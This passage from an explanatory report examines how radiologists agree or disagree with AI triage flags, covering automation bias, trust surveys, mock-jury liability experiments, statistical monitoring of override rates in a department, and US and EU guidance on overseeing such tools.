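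Five of the written comments raised legal worries. "It could potentially 'frame' me," one radiologist wrote. Seven comments mentioned late or missing results. Late results can add to the legal worry because a flag that arrives after the radiologist has signed the report leaves a record of a disagreement they had no chance to consider.

Second-guessing was more common among radiologists without specialist training in brain imaging (38%) than among neuroradiologists (17%), but the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance.

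### Why self-report cannot measure complacency

Only four radiologists, all non-neuroradiologists, said they checked AI-negative scans less thoroughly. Del Gaizo warns against treating this as a measure of complacency. Radiologists can't report lapses they don't notice, and someone who skips part of a scan doesn't know what was there. Alberdi and colleagues found that they may not even notice when the software gets worse.

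Radiologists may also be reluctant to admit careless reading, even anonymously. Those who have used the tool for years may already check less as a habit, so they would not report checking less "than usual". On the other hand, a radiologist who admits to checking less may still find every bleed. The true share of complacent radiologists could therefore be well above or below 6.2%, and a larger survey with the same question would not fix these problems.

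Radiologists elsewhere tend to see over-reliance as a problem for other people or for the future. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists with AI experience at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. Seven raised automation bias or dependence on AI, usually as a future risk. One instead expected that wanting to catch the system's mistakes would make them more alert.

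*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey that asked breast radiologists in Sweden whether their profession risked becoming overconfident in AI. About 30% saw little risk, 28% saw a considerable risk and the rest were uncertain. In written comments, respondents suggested that inexperienced colleagues were more at risk. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues partly supports this view, although very experienced radiologists also did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

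Measuring complacency requires observing what readers do, as the eye-tracking experiments did.

### How much trust varies, and how loosely it predicts use

In the Swedish survey, 53.2% of respondents would trust AI assessments of screening mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree, 38.3% were uncertain and 8.5% had low trust. Of the 105 radiologists invited, 47 replied, in late 2021. Almost half of those who replied had never used AI at work, so many were predicting how much they would trust it. The survey did not define "trust". Högberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between trust and experience with AI (correlation −0.05), though with 47 respondents they could have missed a moderate one.

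One respondent trusted AI on easy cases, where radiologists need it least, but not when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. Trust limited to easy cases would have little effect on disagreements, which tend to occur on difficult scans.

Eleven of the 18 radiologists interviewed described their view of AI as positive and five as mixed. Sixteen said that the institution behind a system mattered to their trust, and ten said that colleagues' opinions influenced them. Two would not use even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that a radiologist may personally trust a tool but not use it until the hospital has formally validated it.

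Researchers have rarely measured trust and behaviour together. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Some used several methods:

| How the study measured trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Participants' own ratings | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as how often people overrode the AI | 17 |
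| Whether trust matched the AI's correctness | 6 |

The review concludes that this evidence can't establish how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction. A department therefore can't reliably predict its disagreement rate from a trust score.

### Mock jurors and the missed finding

Radiologists have practical reasons to think about lawsuits. Diagnostic errors feature in 71.3% of radiology malpractice claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Recent payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197.

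Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the chest X-ray experiment with a sham AI, published a mock-jury experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. They gave 1,334 adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 of them and lung cancer for the other 682. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

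| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, about 17 fewer jurors in every 100 sided with the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, the result was not significantly different from having no AI (p = 0.33).

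When jurors in the brain-bleed case learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share siding with the plaintiff fell by 24 percentage points and the penalty for rejecting the flag disappeared. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than six points, which could easily be chance if the five groups were about the same size. The researchers suggest that jurors may have viewed the two diseases and outcomes differently. The missed bleed caused permanent brain damage, and the missed cancer led to the patient's death.

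In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right until they hear about its errors. That may be true, but jurors could also have reasoned that the bleed must have been visible if software detected it. That sensible inference would count against the radiologist even if jurors knew that AI makes mistakes.

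Jurors also knew that the patient had a bleed, which the radiologist could not know when deciding. The radiologist saw many flags, most of which may have been false, but the lawsuit concerns one that was correct. The 50% figure gave jurors some idea of the radiologist's position, but the share of false flags was higher, at 79%, in both the veterans' study and the Danish emergency study. A defence lawyer in either setting would have had a stronger argument.

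### Reading the scan twice

The same research group tested whether the order of reading matters in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who reported no brain bleed although the AI had correctly flagged one. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the flag.

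Nearly 75% of participants found that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the added legal risk of rejecting the flag. The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist still missed the bleed.

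In the version where the radiologist read the scan twice, the radiologist also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Jurors may have valued that independence more than the extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's answer, would separate the two explanations.

### How liability could reduce rejected flags without changing belief

Rejecting a flag exposes the radiologist to this extra legal risk only if the flag was right. Neither mock-jury experiment tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false flag. Some evidence suggests that following AI is the safer choice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment with 2,000 US adults in which doctors who followed AI advice appeared to face less legal risk than many people expect.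 However, the experiment concerned treatment choices, not the reading of scans.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A simple model shows how this could change a report. A radiologist who wants to keep the expected cost of errors low should report a possible bleed whenever its probability is above this threshold:

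threshold = cost of a false report / (cost of a false report + cost of a missed bleed)

Suppose a missed bleed is 19 times as bad for the radiologist as a false report. The threshold for reporting a bleed is then 1/20, or 5%. In the first mock-jury experiment, a correct AI flag raised the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff by a factor of 1.3. If a correct flag makes a missed bleed worse for the radiologist by the same factor, the threshold falls to 3.9%. A radiologist who has considered the flag and still puts the chance of a bleed at 4.5% would then report a possible bleed, but would reject the flag without the added legal penalty, even though their opinion of the scan and the AI is the same in both cases.

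If the model is right, the effect is confined to borderline scans. The model may also overestimate the effect, because a missed bleed has bad consequences besides lawsuits, and an AI flag doesn't make those any worse. But radiologists act on the legal risk they perceive, which may be larger than the real risk.

Radiologists can also compromise by describing a doubtful finding and recommending another scan. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein warns that such "defensive medicine" could raise costs and make patients anxious. This practice would also lower the rejection rate in a department that counts hedged reports as acceptances, even though its radiologists still think the flags are false.

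The incentive is much weaker on unflagged scans, because mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a finding that the AI also missed no more harshly than one who had no AI. Fear of liability should therefore lead radiologists to reject fewer flags but have little effect on the findings they report in unflagged scans. The five-year lung-clot study found this pattern, but it has other possible explanations. Legal risk already existed when that tool was introduced, so it could explain the fall in rejected flags only if radiologists grew more worried about it over time.

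### Missing evidence from courts and hospitals

Mock jurors respond to a short written description, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate. Real verdicts would be better evidence, but most malpractice cases settle, and those that go to trial can take years. Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents establish how AI affects malpractice liability in fields like radiology.

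An Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death involved software that screens for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case illustrates how a contract can leave responsibility with the doctor, but not how a jury would treat a radiologist who overruled a correct alert.

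These studies also provide no direct evidence that radiologists change their readings because they fear legal consequences. The survey recorded how respondents felt, and the mock-jury experiments measured the public's judgement. The closest evidence is a small rise in false alarms when the sham AI's answers were kept on file, although nobody in that experiment could be sued.

Changes in the law could provide a better test. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays if a patient sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an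 AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor to be responsible for harmful errors.

Such a law might not make radiologists any more willing to reject flags. It would protect a radiologist who accepted a false flag, but might not protect one who rejected a correct flag, because the AI would have made no error. The law could therefore make agreement safer without changing the risk of disagreement. The disclosure rule might help more, since mock jurors were more lenient in the brain-bleed case when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

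If some states pass such laws and others don't, researchers could compare how rejection rates change in each group. If the rates changed only in the states with new laws, and the software was the same and the patients similar, that would be much stronger evidence that liability affects what radiologists report.

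## Monitoring disagreement in a radiology department

Comparing states with different liability laws would take years. A single department can start sooner, using records it mostly already has and running small experiments where those records aren't enough.

At the average rates from the five-year lung-clot study, the tool would flag 100 scans a month in a department that reads 940 lung scans, and radiologists would reject 16 of the flags. They would also report a clot on 15 of the 840 unflagged scans. The table gives a monitoring procedure for this department, assuming that logging an opinion takes 15 seconds and re-reading a scan takes five minutes.

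| Step | Monthly cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the software version, when each AI result arrived and when the radiologist signed the report | Little, once IT staff have automated it | The log identifies individual radiologists, so few people should have access |
| On a random 10% of scans, ask for a yes or no before showing the AI result | 94 answers, about 25 minutes | A correct alert reaches the radiologist slightly later |
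| Chart rejected flags and unflagged findings separately | An hour or two to check how software classified the reports | Managers may be tempted to judge individuals by the charts |
| Re-read all 31 disagreements, 20 accepted flags and 100 scans that both the AI and the radiologist called clear | 151 readings, about 13 hours | Reviewers must report a missed clot at once, so they can't leave disagreements until the end of the month |
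| Hide the AI result on a random 10% of scans | 94 scans, plus approval and software changes | Some patients lose whatever protection the AI offers |

### Keeping the record

The log should also include failed runs and the scanner that took each image. Brady and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain-bleed tool that gets worse at one hospital. The log shows that the errors all come from one CT machine and began after a software upgrade to that machine. Without the scanner's identity, the department might blame the tool or its radiologists.

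They also suggest keeping a fixed set of test scans and running the tool on it regularly. If the tool's answers on these scans change, the tool has changed. If they stay the same, a shift in disagreement probably comes from the radiologists, the patients or the scanners.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless radiologists have incorporated them into their normal reporting. But it also lists monitoring data among the documents a practice should keep. A quality log kept outside the patient's record may satisfy both recommendations, though the department should ask its lawyers who could demand to see the log.

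### Asking for an opinion first

If radiologists log a yes or no before the AI result appears, the department can see who changed their mind, which it can't see from the final report alone. The choice of scans must not depend on the AI's answer. Suppose the department asked for an opinion on half of the flagged scans and a tenth of the unflagged ones, to collect more useful cases. It would ask about 50 flagged scans and 84 unflagged ones, so a radiologist who was asked could infer that the chance of a flag had risen from 11% to 37%.

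Moving a scan to the top of the list also reveals that the AI flagged it. This matters less where alerts usually arrive after the radiologist has opened the scan, as they did in the lung-clot study. Radiologists should be free to skip the question when a patient is too ill to wait, and the log should record that they did.

Radiologists may look harder than usual at scans where they have to commit to an answer, so the department should leave these scans out of its main charts and plot them separately.

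### Re-reading and hiding

The random sample of agreed negatives is the most expensive part of the review and the easiest to cut, but it is the only part that can find clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed. After a year, reviewers would have re-read 1,200 of about 9,900 such scans. Even if they found no missed clots, there could still be as many as 30 among the 9,900.

Hiding the AI result on some scans shows what radiologists report without it. Suppose they report a clot on 84% of flagged scans when they can see the flag, and would report one on 74% of the same scans if they could not. If the department hid ten flags a month, it would need about 16 months to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Experts would then have to re-read the scans to find out whether the extra diagnoses were right.

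When the AI is turned off to compare reading with and without it, the display must show that no AI result is available. The usual mark for a negative result would mislead the radiologist and could endanger the patient. But a radiologist who knows that the AI is off may search more carefully, so the comparison may underestimate how much the tool reduces vigilance.

Hiding results from radiologists is easiest to justify before the tool goes live, because patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had. Once the tool is live, the department could show the result as soon as the radiologist commits to a report, as the German breast-screening programme did, and let the radiologist amend the report. That protects patients from most missed findings but not from a longer wait. If flags bring urgent scans forward, hiding them could delay treatment, and the department probably shouldn't do it. If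 they don't, the department should consult an ethics committee before hiding them, including about whether patients must consent.

### How much the rates vary by chance

If radiologists reject 16 of 100 flags in a month, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 10% to 24%. If they reject 12 of 100 the next month, the observed rate has fallen by four points. A fall at least that large would happen about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate were 16% in both months.

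The number of flagged scans needed in each period to detect a change from rate *p* to rate *q* is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a fall from 16% to 12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 = 1,176

The department would need nearly 1,200 flags before the change and as many after it, or about a year of flags in each period. It would need far fewer to detect a larger change.

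| Change | Scans needed in each period | Time needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected flags fall from 16% to 12% | 1,176 flagged | 12 months |
| Rejected flags fall from 16% to 8% | 255 flagged | 2–3 months |
| Rejected flags fall from 30% to 12% | 76 flagged | Less than a month |
| Unflagged findings fall from 1.8% to 0.9% | 2,574 unflagged | 3 months |

These are minimum figures. They treat every scan as independent, but radiologists differ, and a change in the rota can move the rate.

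A monthly chart needs limits so that staff know when to investigate. With 95% limits, the two charts together would give a false alarm about once every ten months. Wider limits of three standard deviations, from 5% to 27% for rejected flags, would nearly eliminate false alarms, but if the underlying rate fell to 12%, a single month's figure would hardly ever fall outside them. The department could use the wide limits each month to catch a sudden collapse, and compare whole years to catch a slow decline.

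### Why ranking radiologists misleads

Suppose 20 radiologists each review 60 of the department's 1,200 flags a year, and each has a 16% chance of rejecting any given flag. By luck alone, the highest rejection rate among them would typically be about 25% and the lowest about 8%. A manager who ranked them would see a threefold difference even though all 20 were equally likely to reject a flag.

A stricter rule works better than checking each radiologist against a 95% interval, because with 20 people there is a 64% chance that at least one falls outside it by luck. The chance that any of the 20 would reject a third or more of their flags by luck is under 2%, so a radiologist who did would merit a closer look.

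Even a real difference in how often radiologists reject the AI tool's flags can come from the scans they read rather than how they judge them. If clots are less common among patients scanned on the night shift, a larger share of the flags on that shift will be false, and the radiologists who cover it should reject more of them. The radiologist who rejects the most flags may also be the only one who recognizes the false ones.

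The American College of Radiology says practices "may" track how often radiologists override the AI, to find people who need training or models that perform poorly. This is reasonable if an unusual rate leads to a review of cases, but the rate alone can't show whether the problem is the person or the model.

### What a change in the rates could mean

| Pattern | Possible causes | Confirming check |
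|---|---|---|
| Rejected flags fall while the tool's positive predictive value (its precision) stays steady | Radiologists accept more false flags, reject fewer real ones or hedge more often | Re-read accepted flags and count the false ones |
| Unflagged findings fall towards zero | Radiologists search less carefully, the tool misses less or clots have become rarer | Re-read agreed negatives, and compare with scans on which the AI result was hidden |
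| Both rates rise after an update | The new version is less accurate at this hospital, failed runs count as negatives or the new display confuses radiologists | Run both versions on the same stored scans, and count failed runs |
| One radiologist is far from the rest | Chance, different patients, late alerts or a real difference in skill or reliance | Have experts re-read that radiologist's accepted and rejected flags, mixed with those of colleagues |

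In the first pattern, the number of false flags helps distinguish the causes. Suppose 16 of every 100 flags are false. If radiologists used to reject 25 of every 100 and now reject 16, they may have stopped rejecting real clots. If they now reject only 8, they must be accepting at least 8 false flags.

A single month can be enough to show a real fall in unflagged findings. If the department usually has 15 a month, chance would almost never produce a month with three or fewer. An improved version of the tool could cause such a fall, so the department should check the software log before it questions anyone's vigilance.

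A changed threshold is unlikely to explain a rise in both the rate of rejected flags and the rate of unflagged findings. A lower threshold usually produces more false flags but fewer missed clots, so the first rate would rise while the second fell. A change in how common clots are also tends to move the two rates in opposite directions. A rise in both suggests that the tool has become less accurate, or that radiologists have become more likely to disagree with it when it is right.

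Updates can greatly change an AI tool's output. Brady and colleagues cite a breast-screening product whose recall rate changed so much after an update that its users had to recalibrate the threshold.

### Reading before the AI result appears

If reviews show that radiologists accept too many false flags, the department could have them read every scan before seeing the AI's answer. This would preserve their independent opinion. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag.

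There is much less evidence that it makes diagnoses more accurate. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein, who ran the sham-AI experiment, calls it a possible safeguard but says more research is needed. He recommends experiments in which radiologists read the same cases under different workflows.

If a second look adds 30 seconds to each of 940 scans a month, the policy also adds nearly eight hours of reading time. Radiologists who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correct flag, so the policy could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. The department can check for this by re-reading scans with rejected flags from before and after the change.

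### Changing the threshold or the patients

Suppose 84 of a month's 100 flags are true and 16 are false, and raising the alert threshold would remove eight false flags and three true ones. The share of flags that are false would fall from 16% to 9%, but three more patients with clots would go unflagged that month.

The student experiments with warning systems suggest that fewer false alarms would make people more willing to trust a system, both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. For a radiologist, more trust when there is no alarm could be dangerous if the higher threshold used to reduce false alarms also makes the tool miss more clots. Nobody has shown how large either effect is in radiologists at work.

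The department could instead restrict the tool to patients who are more likely to have the finding. Brady and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which is more common in inpatients than in patients generally, so a tool that reads only inpatients' chest X-rays raises fewer false flags. The patients left out get no help from the AI. The American College of Radiology offers a calculator that predicts a commercial tool's errors from how common the disease is locally, which could help a department choose between the options.

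Either change would lower the expected rejection rate without any change in the radiologists, so the department should start a new count.

### Telling radiologists how cases turned out

Brady and colleagues recommend measuring the combined accuracy of radiologist and AI and giving radiologists directed feedback. They cite no trial showing that such feedback reduces over-reliance. In the digit-search experiment, students learned after every answer whether they had been right, but still gave the cues too little weight.

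Radiologists get far less feedback than those students did. With 16 rejected flags a month among 20 radiologists, each would hear about fewer than one of their own a month on average. Discussing everyone's cases at a meeting would give each radiologist more to learn from.

The meeting should cover both real clots that radiologists dismissed and false flags that they accepted. If it covers only the dismissed clots, radiologists will learn to accept flags.

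### Showing how sure the AI is

A study presented at the 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) tested a display that shows radiologists when to rely on the AI. According to *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the system puts each mammogram in one of three zones: one where a positive prediction is reliable, one where a negative prediction is reliable, and an uncertain one where radiologists should use their own judgement.

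| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.)

The idea fits the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI did harm mainly when its predictions were uncertain. The gains are also large, but specificity, positive predictive value and overall accuracy (area under the curve) did not differ significantly. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations are needed.

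The patients were also very different from those in ordinary screening. An unassisted negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about a third of the mammograms the readers called clear contained cancer. The effect could be much smaller in a screening programme, where nearly all women are healthy. A test of automation bias would also need to measure whether readers followed fewer wrong suggestions, and these figures measure only overall accuracy.

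A department that adopts such a display should count uncertain scans separately. The AI gives no answer on these scans for a radiologist to reject, so counting them as agreements would artificially lower the disagreement rate.

Simpler changes to the display may also matter. Brady and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules in which many radiologists preferred markings on the image, but only a minimal text display improved their performance, so radiologists' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

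### Why an agreement target would corrupt the measure

A hospital that has paid for a tool to flag blood clots may want radiologists to agree with it on, say, 90% of flags. If 16 of every 100 flags are false, a radiologist who is always right agrees with only 84. To reach 90, radiologists would have to report at least six clots that don't exist for every 100 flags, and those patients might receive blood thinners they don't need.

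A minimum rate of disagreement would be no better. If the tool improved until only five flags in 100 were false, requiring radiologists to reject at least ten would force them to dismiss five real clots. Radiologists could also meet either target by changing how they word doubtful reports, without changing their opinion of the scans.

An override rate can act as a target even if the department never officially sets one. If radiologists learn that a high override rate leads to extra training, they may override less, and the chart will then partly measure their wish to avoid attention. A department can reduce this risk by leaving individual rates out of appraisals and setting targets for the monitoring itself, such as re-reading every disagreement within two working days.

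### What professional guidance asks for

In their 2024 statement for five radiology societies, Brady and colleagues say that comparing reports with AI output is a common way to monitor triage tools. They ask departments to re-evaluate every AI model at least once a year, and suggest doing so again when the manufacturer issues a new version. They say departments could also check a random sample of cases against an independent standard. They don't recommend a particular disagreement rate.

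They acknowledge that continuous monitoring built in-house is probably too expensive for most institutions. In a survey they cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. At the time, they knew of no specific rule requiring manufacturers to monitor long-term performance, although the FDA's planned approach to AI devices included monitoring in use.

The American College of Radiology's 2026 practice parameter, which took effect on 1 October, gives more operational detail. Under it, practices should set up a governance group that includes at least one physician who uses the tools, record each model's version and deployment date, and have a way to track performance. They should also review harm that may be related to AI as part of their existing peer-learning programmes. Manufacturers should tell customers before deploying a new version, and the College encourages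 them to provide confidence scores where regulation allows.

Tracking overrides is optional, and the American College of Radiology warns that the whole document is educational and does not set a legal standard of care. The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor their tools. A registry could show whether other hospitals saw the same change after an update, though their patients may differ.

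### The EU's provision on automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay aware of the risk of trusting the output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI-enabled medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because an outside body must assess them before sale. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to these devices yet. An amending regulation published in July 2026 delayed the rules by a year for AI in regulated products, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

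A tool already on the market by then may stay exempt from the new duties for longer. According to the law firm Cooley, manufacturers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline if they don't significantly change its design.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), providers must enable awareness of automation bias. This requirement is modest, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still accept a false flag. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often this happens or to set a limit on it. A hospital that wants to measure it will still have to re-read scans.

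The provision may also change before it applies. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the EU's medical-device rules the main framework for AI devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.
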